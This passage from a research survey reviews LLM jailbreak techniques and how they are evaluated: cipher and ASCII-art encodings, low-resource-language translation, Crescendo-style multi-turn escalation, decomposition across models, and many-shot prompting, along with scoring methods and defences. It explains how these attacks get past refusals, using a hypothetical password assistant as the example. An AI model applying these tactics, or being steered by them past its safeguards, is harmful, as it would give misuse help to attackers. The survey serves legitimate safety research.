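The three encodings that both models could read complicate the conclusion. Dividing the unsafe rate by the valid rate roughly estimates how often a model replied unsafely once it had understood the request. This is about 78% for GPT-3.5 and 68% for GPT-4 with ASCII, 75% and 47% with the UTF codes, and 37% and 11% with the Unicode codes. In this domain, then, GPT-4 was more exposed mainly because it could read more, and it refused more of what it read. The estimate is crude because the two rates come from samples of different sizes, and the pattern may not hold in other domains. Across all 11 domains,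 ASCII produced unsafe replies 23.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 72.1% on GPT-4. If GPT-3.5 could read as much in the other domains, reading ability alone would not explain a gap that wide.

SelfCipher contains no cipher. The request and the examples are in ordinary language, and the system prompt casts the model as an expert in an unspecified "Cipher Code". It still did about as well as the real ciphers. The harmful examples alone can't explain this, since without the role they got unsafe replies from GPT-4 only 1.0% of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the prompt evokes a "secret cipher" inside the model. A more ordinary explanation is that the role and the examples together form an effective jailbreak, in which case they also account for part of the real ciphers' success. The test doesn't include a cipher by itself, so it can't separate the cipher's effect from that of the role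 and examples. SelfCipher also requires control of the system prompt.

Ciphers that couldn't have appeared in the training data failed, so the models seem to have relied more on earlier exposure than on the explanation in the prompt. A current model might manage with the explanation alone, which would give an attacker far more ciphers to choose from. In the team's early trials, models without the special system prompt tended to translate an enciphered request into plain language instead of replying in cipher. This suggests a defence in which the model or a filter first translates the request into plain language, a form that ordinary refusal training covers.

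### Words drawn as pictures, and emoji

*ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) hides only the words most likely to cause a refusal. It replaces them with ASCII art, which is a picture made of keyboard characters, and leaves the rest of the request in plain English.

They first tested whether models could read such pictures. GPT-4 did best but identified only 25% of single letters and digits and 3% of strings of two to four characters. Llama-2's accuracy on single characters rose from 1% with 7 billion parameters to 10% with 70 billion. Giving the models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step helped only a little.

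This looks like a counterexample to the capability condition, because the attack worked on models that could hardly read the pictures. Jiang and colleagues report that it got unsafe answers from all five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and that on average it did better than five alternatives, including a plain request and the nested stories of *DeepInception*. They attribute this to the model inferring the missing word from the words around it. If someone asks the password assistant "What is the ▢ you were told to keep secret?", the assistant must still understand the request, but it can do so from the context without reading what is in the box.

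A model that guesses the wrong word will answer a different question, and its answer may look harmful but be of no use to the attacker. The results of *ArtPrompt* therefore depend heavily on whether the scoring compares the answer with the original request. The models tested are also out of date, and a newer model that reads the pictures correctly could either answer more accurately or refuse more often.

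*Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* (2026) tested prompts containing emoji on four open models and found that some got past the safeguards, with results that varied by model. According to the paper, emoji may not match a filter's keywords, and they complicate tokenization, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. This makes emoji similar to altered spelling, another small change to the surface of a prompt. In tests by Shen's team, typos in a tenth of the words were enough to make a blocked prompt work again.

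Earlier work cited in the paper used emoji to evade safety classifiers and the AI judges that score jailbreaks. An automated judge may therefore miss harmful content in an answer that contains emoji, making the attack look less successful than it was.

### Languages with little training text

Translating a request takes less skill than putting it into cipher, because free software can do the translation. Translated prompts are also short. In tests by Chu and colleagues, Zulu requests averaged 38 tokens (words or parts of words), while popular handwritten templates averaged 677.

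In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate harmful requests into low-resource languages and submitted them to GPT-4. They reported a 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic. That same year, Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, the dataset of translated prompts mentioned earlier, to test whether safeguards work in languages other than English.

Chu and colleagues' Zulu results suggest that the weakness was real and wasn't confined to GPT-4. The averages in the table above understate it, because they include questions that the models answered even without a jailbreak. With Zulu, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to more than half of the questions in every category except privacy. One of those categories was terrorist content, where the eight models answered only 8% of plain requests on average.

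Transliteration, or writing one language in the script of another, falls between a language and an encoding. Giarrusso and colleagues place it in this family and cite a 2024 study of jailbreaks in transliterated Arabic and Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic with Latin letters and digits. There is plenty of Arabic training text, but safety data may include little transliterated Arabic. Code-switching, or mixing two languages in one message, belongs in this family for the same reason. Both are common among multilingual people.

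The gap between languages therefore harms people who aren't attacking anything. An attacker chooses Zulu because the safeguards are weak, but a Zulu speaker gets the same weak safeguards just by writing normally. If a person in distress asks for dangerous advice, a model might refuse in English and suggest where to find help, but give the advice in Zulu. For Zulu speakers, the attack's success rate is the rate at which the model ordinarily complies with harmful requests.

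A developer could block requests in languages its filters can't read, or flag them as suspicious, but this could harm the people who write in those languages, most of whom are asking ordinary questions. Extending the refusal training and the filters to those languages is fairer. However, Giarrusso and colleagues point out that training a detector for many languages requires labelled examples of attacks, which are scarce or missing for most languages, including Italian. Zulu and Scots Gaelic are unlikely to have more.

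### Empty jailbreaks

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result. Yong's paper had included the beginning of an answer in which GPT-4 seemed to explain how to make an explosive device. Souly's team sent GPT-4 the same request, translated the same way, and read the complete answers. GPT-4 didn't refuse, and its answers began much like the published one, but the steps that followed were only to plan, collect materials, build and test, with nothing specific about explosives.

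The researchers suspected that many published success rates had this problem, because scoring often checked only for a refusal. They built StrongREJECT, a benchmark with 313 forbidden requests and an automated judge. The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a five-point scale that the researchers convert to a range from 0 to 1:

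score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that doesn't refuse but is neither specific nor convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

To check the judge, the team had five people rate 1,361 answers obtained with 17 jailbreaks, on the same 0-to-1 scale. On average, a search for typical refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 higher than the raters did, while the StrongREJECT judge scored them only 0.01 higher. Most of the older automated methods also overrated the answers.

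Souly and colleagues then tested whether jailbreaks make a model less capable. To separate ability from willingness to answer, they ran two experiments in which refusal played no part. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse. In the other, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers. The researchers noticed this especially with unusual encodings.

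This makes sense for encodings because the model has to decode the request as well as answer it, and sometimes has to encode the answer too. A single mistake can spoil the result. If the assistant in the earlier example gets one letter of the password wrong in Morse code, the password won't work, even though the model gave a full answer.

### Measuring the jailbreak tax

StrongREJECT still relies on a model to judge whether an answer is convincing. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this by using questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to bypass the refusals, and checked whether the answers were right.

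They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the relative drop in accuracy from a baseline, which is the same model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse. Accuracy under the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answered, so the tax is separate from the success rate. For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right at baseline. Under a jailbreak, it answers 50 and gets 36 of those right, which is 72%. The success rate is 50%, and the tax is (90 − 72) / 90, or 20%.

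The study tested eight jailbreaks, mainly on three sizes of Llama 3.1. An attack that gives the model many examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly. PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers, reduced accuracy on school mathematics by as much as 92%. An attack's success rate didn't predict how much accuracy the model lost, and the largest Llama model lost about as much as the smaller ones.

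One of the eight attacks was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, following Deng and colleagues. On the hardest competition problems, it reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by more than 40%, from 44.5% to less than 27%. Because the problems were harmless, this result also matters for ordinary speakers of these languages. A student who asks for help in Swahili may get worse mathematics than one who asks in English, although translation errors could account for some of the loss.

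Refusals created for an experiment may not behave like real ones, so the researchers also rewrote school problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards would refuse them. As a control, they rewrote the same problems to involve unicorns and magic potions. PAIR got answers to over 99% of the refused problems. Accuracy losses were smaller than in the other tests, with a maximum of 26% for any attack.

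Souly and colleagues rated PAIR among the most effective jailbreaks, with useful answers, while Nikolić and colleagues found that it had the highest jailbreak tax. The type of question may explain the difference. A mathematics problem has one right answer, so a rewrite that changes a number ruins it, but a request for a deceptive message has many acceptable answers. For a similar reason, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *JailMeter* that mathematics and biology questions may not represent real malicious requests. The tax for an encoding probably also varies with the task and is highest where a small error matters most. Nikolić and colleagues did not measure the tax for ciphers or Base64.

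### Scoring for correctness

Work in 2026 has focused on answers that look right. Huang and colleagues tested 11 jailbreaks on GPT-4o mini with 60 harmful questions, removed the refusals, and labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand. Their scoring system, JailMeter, first removes text unrelated to the original question, such as story or role-play, and then judges whether the rest is a complete answer. It agreed with the human labels 97% of the time. But the labels reflect whether an answer was complete, clear and on topic, so a thorough answer with false instructions could still count as a success.

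In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) present SEAV, a system meant to catch such answers. It splits an answer into steps, checks each step by web search, and checks whether the steps are in a workable order. It then scores the whole answer from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.25 as a success.

The test of SEAV used 154 answers in which models had deliberately given false information instead of refusing. A good judge should reject nearly all of these. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% as successful jailbreaks and an ordinary AI judge counted 57.8%, while SEAV did best at 42.2%. Nobody checked each answer separately, so some of those SEAV accepted may have been accurate.

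Wu and colleagues used SEAV to rescore answers that existing benchmarks had labelled as successes. On three of four benchmarks, between 22% and 51% of these answers scored below the threshold of 0.25, which marks an answer as only minimally usable, so most of the rejected answers were probably of little value to an attacker.

StrongREJECT's poor result seems to conflict with *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which ranks it among the strongest judges on two datasets. The results probably differ because the judge was compared against different standards. StrongREJECT separates empty answers from detailed ones, but it has no step for checking facts, and Souly and colleagues instruct the judge to give the higher score when in doubt. A detailed false answer can therefore get the highest score. The method is still in use, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026)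 reproduces its rubric almost unchanged.

### Which encoding results hold up

The finding that these techniques can prevent refusals is well supported for models from 2023 and 2024. Chu and colleagues counted an answer only if it contained what the attacker had asked for and did more than translate or rephrase the question. GPT-4, which they used as the judge, agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 640 answers. The high rates for Zulu on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 therefore count answers with the requested content, not just missing refusals. Base64 also worked on GPT-4 by this standard, but its success rate was only 11 percentage points higher than that of plain requests.

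The 43% rate for Scots Gaelic isn't a reliable measure of useful help, because Souly's team received empty answers. Their finding also lowers confidence in the Zulu figures, since an AI judge might accept a vague list of steps as the information requested, and nobody has shown that the Zulu answers were correct.

Human readers in the CipherChat study confirmed that GPT-4's enciphered replies made sense, but they checked relevance, not accuracy. Accuracy hardly matters for insults, where the words themselves are the harm, and ASCII codes succeeded almost every time on GPT-4 in that domain. In the crime domain, an unsafe reply may still have contained incorrect instructions. *ArtPrompt* has the further problem that the model can guess words wrongly.

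The best check would be to compare each encoded answer with one from the same model without safeguards, on a task with a verifiable result. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to such models, and suggest using cybersecurity tasks because a tester can run the code to see whether it works.

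## Escalation over several turns

In a conversation, an attacker can spread a request over several messages instead of fitting it into one prompt. Researchers often use the term "multi-turn jailbreak" for three different methods:

- Gradual escalation: the user starts with a harmless question, and each new message builds on the model's last answer.
- Decomposition: the user asks for harmless-looking parts, often in separate conversations, and puts the answers together elsewhere.
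- Persistence: the user keeps asking for the same thing, perhaps in different words, until the model answers.

Suppose a user wants the password from the assistant described earlier. The user could escalate by asking how castles chose their watchwords, then what makes a good one, then how the assistant's own password compares, and finally asking to see it next to the others. The user could decompose the request by asking for one letter in each new chat and writing the letters down on paper. A persistent user could ask for the password twenty times, which can work because models don't always give the same answer. Kumari reports Microsoft's warning that a failed prompt may succeed when repeated or modified.

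Giarrusso and colleagues classify escalation as context poisoning, decomposition as cognitive overload and repeated asking as persuasion. In their version of decomposition, the model may have to recombine the pieces itself, so it eventually sees the whole request. Here, decomposition covers only cases where the pieces are combined outside the conversation.

### How earlier turns change the answer

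A chat model's input for each reply includes the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. If it has already written three paragraphs on a subject, a fourth is a natural continuation, so a refusal is less likely. The user can also refer to those answers with words like "it" or "the second one", so no single message needs to look harmful.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) named this technique Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They tested the mechanism on Llama-2 70B by trying to make the model write a paragraph containing a swear word. They first asked for a history of English profanity, then for a history of the word, and then for a paragraph using "it". They estimated the chance of success from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I cannot".

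With all three messages, the estimated success rate was 99.9%. Without the first, it fell to 17.3%. With the first two messages kept but the word referred to explicitly in the third, it fell below 1%. The earlier turns therefore let the user make the request without the wording that triggered a refusal, rather than wearing down the model's refusals in general. This was only one example, though, and a mild one.

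In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of two versions of Llama-3 8B. One had "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts this activity when the model starts to produce harmful content. The team trained a classifier to recognise harmful answers from the model's internal activity and applied it to the final answers of five successful Crescendo conversations. As they gave the model more of the preceding conversation, the classifier generally marked less of the same answer as harmful. The classifier may have been poor at judging conversations, since it was trained only on single-turn examples.

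The team also pasted each conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The internal activity was nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. This suggests that the model stays consistent with the text in front of it, whether or not it wrote that text. (Fabricated dialogue, covered in the next section, relies on the same behaviour.)

### Crescendo by hand and by machine

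Russinovich and colleagues first tried Crescendo by hand on ten tasks, such as writing an article that calls climate change a hoax. They tested seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, and succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and model, though Gemini's output filter caught the answer in two of those cases. They tried each task up to four times. When a model refused, they usually edited the message and sent it again, which removed the refusal from the conversation.

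They then built Crescendomation, a tool that uses GPT-4 to write each message in response to the target's last reply. They compared it with other attacks on 50 harmful requests, running each of the attacks below ten times per request. Each Crescendo run had up to ten rounds. The many-shot attack is a single long prompt full of examples of compliance, and PAIR, described earlier, repeatedly rewrites one prompt.

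| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, at least one success in ten runs | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, at least one success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |

Crescendo did best on every measure, but its 98% success rate on GPT-4 counts only the best of ten conversations. Some of its successes also involved no escalation. In a separate test of 15 tasks on five models, the quickest success took one message for 13 of the 75 task-model pairs. Most of these tasks were political articles or fiction, which the models may have been fairly willing to write anyway.

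### The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks study

Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran the best-known study of people attacking models through conversation, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited experienced red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three frontier language models before release. The red-teamers attacked four defences, all built on Llama-3 8B, using 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Each person had 30 minutes per request and no limit on messages, and up to three people could try the same request. An attack counted as successful only if human reviewers and GPT-4o both judged the answer harmful.

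The defences were circuit breakers, latent adversarial training (which trains the model to resist disturbances to its internal activity), DERTA (which trains it to refuse even partway through an answer) and CYGNET, a closed system from Gray Swan.

| Defence | Human red-teamers | Best single automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
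| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests. Those tests included only three of these six attacks, along with some others, and may have used a different system prompt.

The study's headline finding is that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had single-digit success rates for automated single-turn attacks. This is true of CYGNET, and of latent adversarial training when each automated attack is counted separately. People succeeded about half the time against circuit breakers, and DERTA was also vulnerable to automated attacks, so the finding doesn't hold for those two defences.

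The whole gap can't be attributed to escalation. About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn, but the red-teamers could use any tactic, and disguised wording and direct requests also worked against all four defences. The red-teamers also had more freedom than the automated attacks, since they could read each reply, change approach and start again. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison. The study shows that automated single-turn tests greatly underestimated what skilled people could do with these models, but it doesn't show which of their advantages mattered most.

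The red-teamers also reported that a defence could affect whether it helped to keep trying in the same conversation. Once the model with circuit breakers had produced gibberish, the rest of the conversation was useless, and they had to go back to an earlier turn or start again. With DERTA, they could often talk the model back into helping after it had refused.

### Newer models under equal limits

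These results are from 2024, on models that are now out of date. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five automated versions of multi-turn attacks on models including GPT-5, released in 2025. They first ran each attack as originally designed, with up to 50 messages and the attack's own AI judge. They then limited every attack to ten messages per request, with no restarts, and counted it as successful only if three AI judges agreed.

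| Attack | GPT-5, original settings | GPT-5, equal limits | GPT-4o, equal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 18.3% | 67.3% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 25.2% | 59.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 11.3% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 10.7% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 7.6% | 17.6% |

The ranking on GPT-5 changed almost completely. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door lost most of their successes because their own judges had been lenient. X-Teaming and ActorBreaker had depended more on extra attempts. Limiting only the number of attempts hardly changed Crescendo's success rate.

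GPT-5 was much harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o, although Zhang and colleagues note that results for commercial models may include the effect of their classifiers. Crescendo and X-Teaming did best under equal limits, and they were the only attacks that wrote each message in response to the conversation so far. Crescendo's success rate fell substantially when the team gave it the message-writing methods of other attacks, which suggests that adapting to the model's replies is an important part of the technique.

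Escalation also affects smaller recent models. In experiments by Meincke and colleagues, a short escalation raised compliance more than any of the other six persuasion principles did.

### Several turns or several tries

The main objection to multi-turn results is that an attacker who sends five messages may simply be getting five chances. If each try has a 10% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

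1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

So persistence alone could raise a success rate from 10% to 41%, with no escalation at all.

If a prompt succeeds 10% of the time on average, repeating it five times should succeed on at most 41% of requests, and on fewer if some requests are harder than others. For example, if one request in ten always works and the other nine never do, five tries still succeed on only 10% of requests. The many-shot attack on GPT-4 shows this effect. Its average success rate was 37% per run, so ten independent runs would have succeeded on 99% of requests if all requests were equally hard, but the actual figure was 86%.

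*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 35% of the time in a single turn and 86% of the time over five turns, and attributes the increase to adapting over the conversation. Five independent tries at 35% would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so simple repetition could also explain the increase. However, 88% is an upper limit for repetition, which might not have done as well as the attack.

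A fair test would give both methods the same number of messages, and the Crescendo results roughly allow this comparison. Ten many-shot prompts produced at least one success on 86% of requests to GPT-4 and 88% of requests to Gemini Pro. A single Crescendo conversation of up to ten rounds succeeded 56% of the time on GPT-4 and 83% on Gemini Pro. By this measure, repeating a strong single prompt worked better than one escalating conversation. However, Crescendo may have needed far fewer than ten messages when it succeeded, and each many-shot prompt was extremely long.

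Other studies give mixed results:

- In *PsychJail* (2026), an attacking model had up to five turns, but the median success came on the first. The researchers had rewarded it for succeeding early, so this doesn't show that later turns are useless, but most of its successes were effectively single-turn jailbreaks.
- *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained an attacker against AI agents and found peak success rates of 73.1% with one turn and 77.4% with up to three. The single-turn attacker was allowed a longer message, but it also settled on short ones.
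- *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations succeeded more often than single prompts when each got one attempt. However, another system wrote the single prompts, and one attempt at a conversation still involves several messages.

This is therefore a good objection to claims that multi-turn attacks are more efficient than repeated single prompts, but a much weaker one to the claim that earlier turns change the model's answer. In the profanity test, the same final message succeeded at very different rates depending on what came before it, which extra tries can't explain.

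### Conversations compressed into one prompt

If these attacks work because of the text that accumulates, the same text should also work in a single message. *M2S* (2025) converts jailbreak conversations written by people into single prompts, and reports that these combine the effectiveness of the conversations with the speed of single prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite similar findings by Aqrawi and Abbasi (2024), who could often condense Crescendo attacks into shorter prompts.

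A compressed prompt gives the attacker only one try, so the number of turns can't explain its success. But this doesn't fully answer the objection about repeated tries, because someone first had to find a successful conversation to compress, which may have taken dozens of attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that pasting in a full transcript isn't a practical attack, because the attacker would have to supply the model's replies.

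### Decomposition and the definition of a jailbreak

With escalation, the model eventually gives a harmful answer. With decomposition, it may never do so.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested models on 300 tasks that each called for a working program with a particular security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, refused. Llama-2 70B was more willing but succeeded only 2% of the time because it usually couldn't write the program. The researchers then asked Opus for a secure program, without mentioning the flaw, and had Llama add the flaw. This succeeded 43% of the time.

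Splitting the task rarely worked when one model did both parts. Llama succeeded 3% of the time and Opus never did. The benefit of using two models depended on the weaker one. Mistral 7B, a small open model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with help from Opus. GPT-4 judged the programs, so some of those it accepted may not have worked.

Opus was arguably not jailbroken here, since it was asked for secure code and wrote it. Jones and colleagues describe the result as misuse "without jailbreaking". *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) likewise notes that an attacker who uses decomposition doesn't need to trick the model, because each question is harmless.

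It's better to treat decomposition as a separate kind of misuse, unless the model's rules forbid one of the parts. If a jailbreak included whatever the attacker eventually makes from the answers, an ordinary chemistry explanation would become part of one because of what a stranger later did with it. Whether the password assistant was jailbroken depends on how the company wrote the rule. Each letter is a small jailbreak if the rule forbids revealing any part of the password, but if it forbids only stating the whole password, the assistant has followed a badly written rule.

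Better refusal training can stop a model from giving a harmful answer at the end of an escalation, but it can't stop decomposition into harmless requests unless the model refuses those too. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes limiting how much forbidden information a model's answers reveal in total, partly by randomising its responses, and shows that this makes the model less useful.

### Filters that follow the conversation

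An output filter may not need the whole conversation to stop an escalation, because the final answer is often recognisably harmful by itself. The earlier turns might even mislead the filter if it reacts to context as Llama-3 did in Bullwinkel's experiments.

Decomposition leaves such a filter much less to detect. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) split 253 harmful tasks for AI agents into three to nine steps each. To check that each step looked harmless, the researchers gave it, without the original task or the other steps, to three guard models, which are trained to detect unsafe content. A filter needs to consider the steps together to detect the harmful task.

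*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) is designed to test monitors that follow a history of messages. It separates cases where one message is harmful from cases where the harm is spread across several. In its harder decomposition test, every other request is harmless and unrelated. The monitor has to flag the conversation within a set window, so it gets no credit for flagging it too early.

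Even a perfect monitor can check only the messages that reach it. An attacker can spread the parts of a task across several accounts or, as in the experiment with Opus and Llama, send the malicious part to a model on their own computer.

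## Many-shot and long-context attacks

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually supply the French, even without an instruction to translate. This is called *in-context learning*, and it generally improves with more examples. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) cites work that extended it to prompts of up to a million tokens, with consistent gains.

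*Many-shot jailbreaking* uses in-context learning to teach a model to comply. The user writes a long series of invented exchanges, or *shots*, in which an assistant answers requests it should refuse, then adds the real request. To attack the password assistant, the user might paste in a hundred exchanges in which another assistant reveals door codes and safe combinations, then ask for the password.

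In a many-shot prompt, the attacker writes both sides of a dialogue and the model replies only once, at the end, whereas in an escalating conversation such as Crescendo, the model writes its own replies and can refuse at any point. Another kind of attack buries the request in long irrelevant text, which gives the model more to read but no examples to follow. Giarrusso and colleagues call this "context saturation" and classify it as cognitive overload. They put many-shot jailbreaking under "data poisoning", their name for filling the conversation with misleading material.

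### The 2024 experiments

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested prompts with up to 256 examples. A model without refusal training wrote the examples, though people could have written them by hand.

The main tests put harmful requests to Claude 2.0. The table shows how often it gave a harmful answer in each of four categories.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
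|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

A test with only a handful of examples would have missed the problem almost entirely. The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens.

Claude 2.0 was easier to push into insulting users. Given examples of an assistant insulting people who asked harmless questions, it did the same more than half the time after about eight examples and more than 90% of the time after 256.

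To compare models from different developers, the team used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the undesirable answer nearly every time once the prompt contained about 128 examples. This shows that all five models learn from bad examples, but answering "yes" to a personality question is much easier than giving dangerous help. The evidence that many-shot prompts produce harmful help comes mainly from Claude 2.0.

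The scores in the table came from a classifier that looked for refusals, so it could count an empty answer as a success. Two other results reduce this concern. Nikolić and colleagues found that many-shot prompts reduced accuracy only slightly. Some members of Anil's team also repeated the test with separate code on 200 requests from HarmBench, using GPT-4 to judge whether each answer fulfilled the request. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0. PAIR, the next best attack in that comparison, succeeded on 2%, while the persuasion method from Zeng's team and a set of handwritten jailbreaks succeeded on none.

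The examples didn't have to match the request. Anil and colleagues asked for deceptive content after giving only examples of discrimination, and the attack failed. With examples from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with matching ones. In most other categories, mismatched examples weakened the attack, but it still improved as the number of examples grew. An attacker therefore doesn't need to already know how to answer the request.

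### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a formula:

average of −log P(harmful reply) = C · n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply, and n is the number of examples. A lower value on the left means that the reply is more likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the model learns from the examples, and K is the floor that the left side approaches as n grows. If K is zero, plotting the left side against n on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with steepness α.

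The formula gives the probability of one exact wording of a harmful answer, not the attack success rate. A model can word a long answer in so many ways that this probability is tiny even when some harmful answer is likely. The measure is useful because it can detect a growing risk before the model gives any harmful answers.

The team found similar curves on six ordinary question-answering tasks, which suggests that the jailbreak is a case of general in-context learning. They also analyzed a simplified mathematical model in which one part of the network averages information from all n examples. In that model, the gap between the expected success rate and its eventual limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This shows how such a law could arise, but the team did not check whether real models work this way.

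Among versions of Claude 2.0 of different sizes, larger models tended to learn faster from the examples in the prompt (a higher α), so they needed fewer of them. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post about the research, calls this particularly concerning because larger models are potentially the most harmful. But the pattern may not hold for every task. On two sets of ordinary questions, a formula in which size doesn't affect the speed of learning fit an older family of models well.

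### Why fine-tuning seemed insufficient

The effect of a defence depends on which part of the formula it changes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose K is 0, C is 4, α is 0.5 and the harmful reply is a single word. With 4 examples, the average is 4 · 4^(−0.5) = 2, so the probability of the reply is e^(−2), or about 14%. With 64 examples, the average falls to 0.5 and the probability rises to about 61%. The table compares this model with two retrained versions.

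| Model | Probability with 1 example | Probability with 64 examples | Examples needed for 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (C = 4, α = 0.5) | 1.8% | 61% | 64 |
| C doubled to 8 | 0.03% | 37% | 256 |
| α halved to 0.25 | 1.8% | 24% | 4,096 |

Against long prompts, doubling C only makes the attacker write four times as many examples, while halving α makes them write 64 times as many. But in a test with one example, doubling C looks like an excellent defence and halving α looks useless.

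In the experiments, ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised C but left α largely unchanged, as did versions that trained the model to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples. Anil and colleagues therefore doubted that such training could be a complete remedy, and Anthropic wrote that fine-tuning had "merely delayed the jailbreak". Anil and colleagues accepted that training might be enough for a model with a limited context window (the amount of text it can take in), but noted that adding another jailbreak to the prompt can lower C again. They argued that a lasting solution would have to reduce α or raise K.

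Changing the prompt before the model reads it worked better, at least in one form. Adding a written warning at both the beginning and the end of a prompt with 205 examples reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Placing 20 examples of refusals in front of the same prompt reduced the rate only to 54%.

The study doesn't establish why the warning worked so much better. Position may have helped, because the model read the second warning just before answering, whereas 205 examples of compliance separated the refusals from the request. The refusals were also outnumbered ten to one. A defence at this level can add a competing instruction or block the prompt altogether, without removing the model's ability to learn from examples, which users want. The study leaves open how often the warning would make Claude refuse harmless requests.

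*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) likens the examples in a many-shot attack to a temporary fine-tuning of the model. It proposes countering them with a single fixed demonstration of safe behaviour, which requires no retraining.

### Replications and a disputed result

Pernisi and colleagues (2024), cited by Giarrusso and colleagues, tried the attack in Italian on four families of open models. The models gave unsafe answers after only a few examples, and did so much more often as the number of examples increased. The attack therefore doesn't depend on English or on very long prompts, at least with open models of that period.

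*PANDAS* (2025) modifies the attack and reports success rates above 60% on Llama 3.1 8B with 64 examples. It also reports that more examples don't always help. One explanation in the paper is that some developers had by then trained their models against long-context attacks, perhaps with particular numbers of examples. If so, the success rate at one length would be a poor guide to the rate at another.

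*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) is the strongest challenge to the pessimism about fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot prompts that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. After training, adding examples to the prompt helped the attack much less, and often not at all. With 48 examples, nearly all the jailbreaks failed. The model also became less likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

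The difference in training probably explains much of the disagreement. Anil's team trained on prompts with up to ten examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful exchanges, or 65 insulting ones, and tested with up to 48. Their model had seen prompts as long as those in the test, so the result doesn't show what would happen with several hundred examples. On one set of questions, they projected that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples, which would need four times the context they used. For that set, at least, fine-tuning may again have raised the number of examples a jailbreak needs without preventing it.

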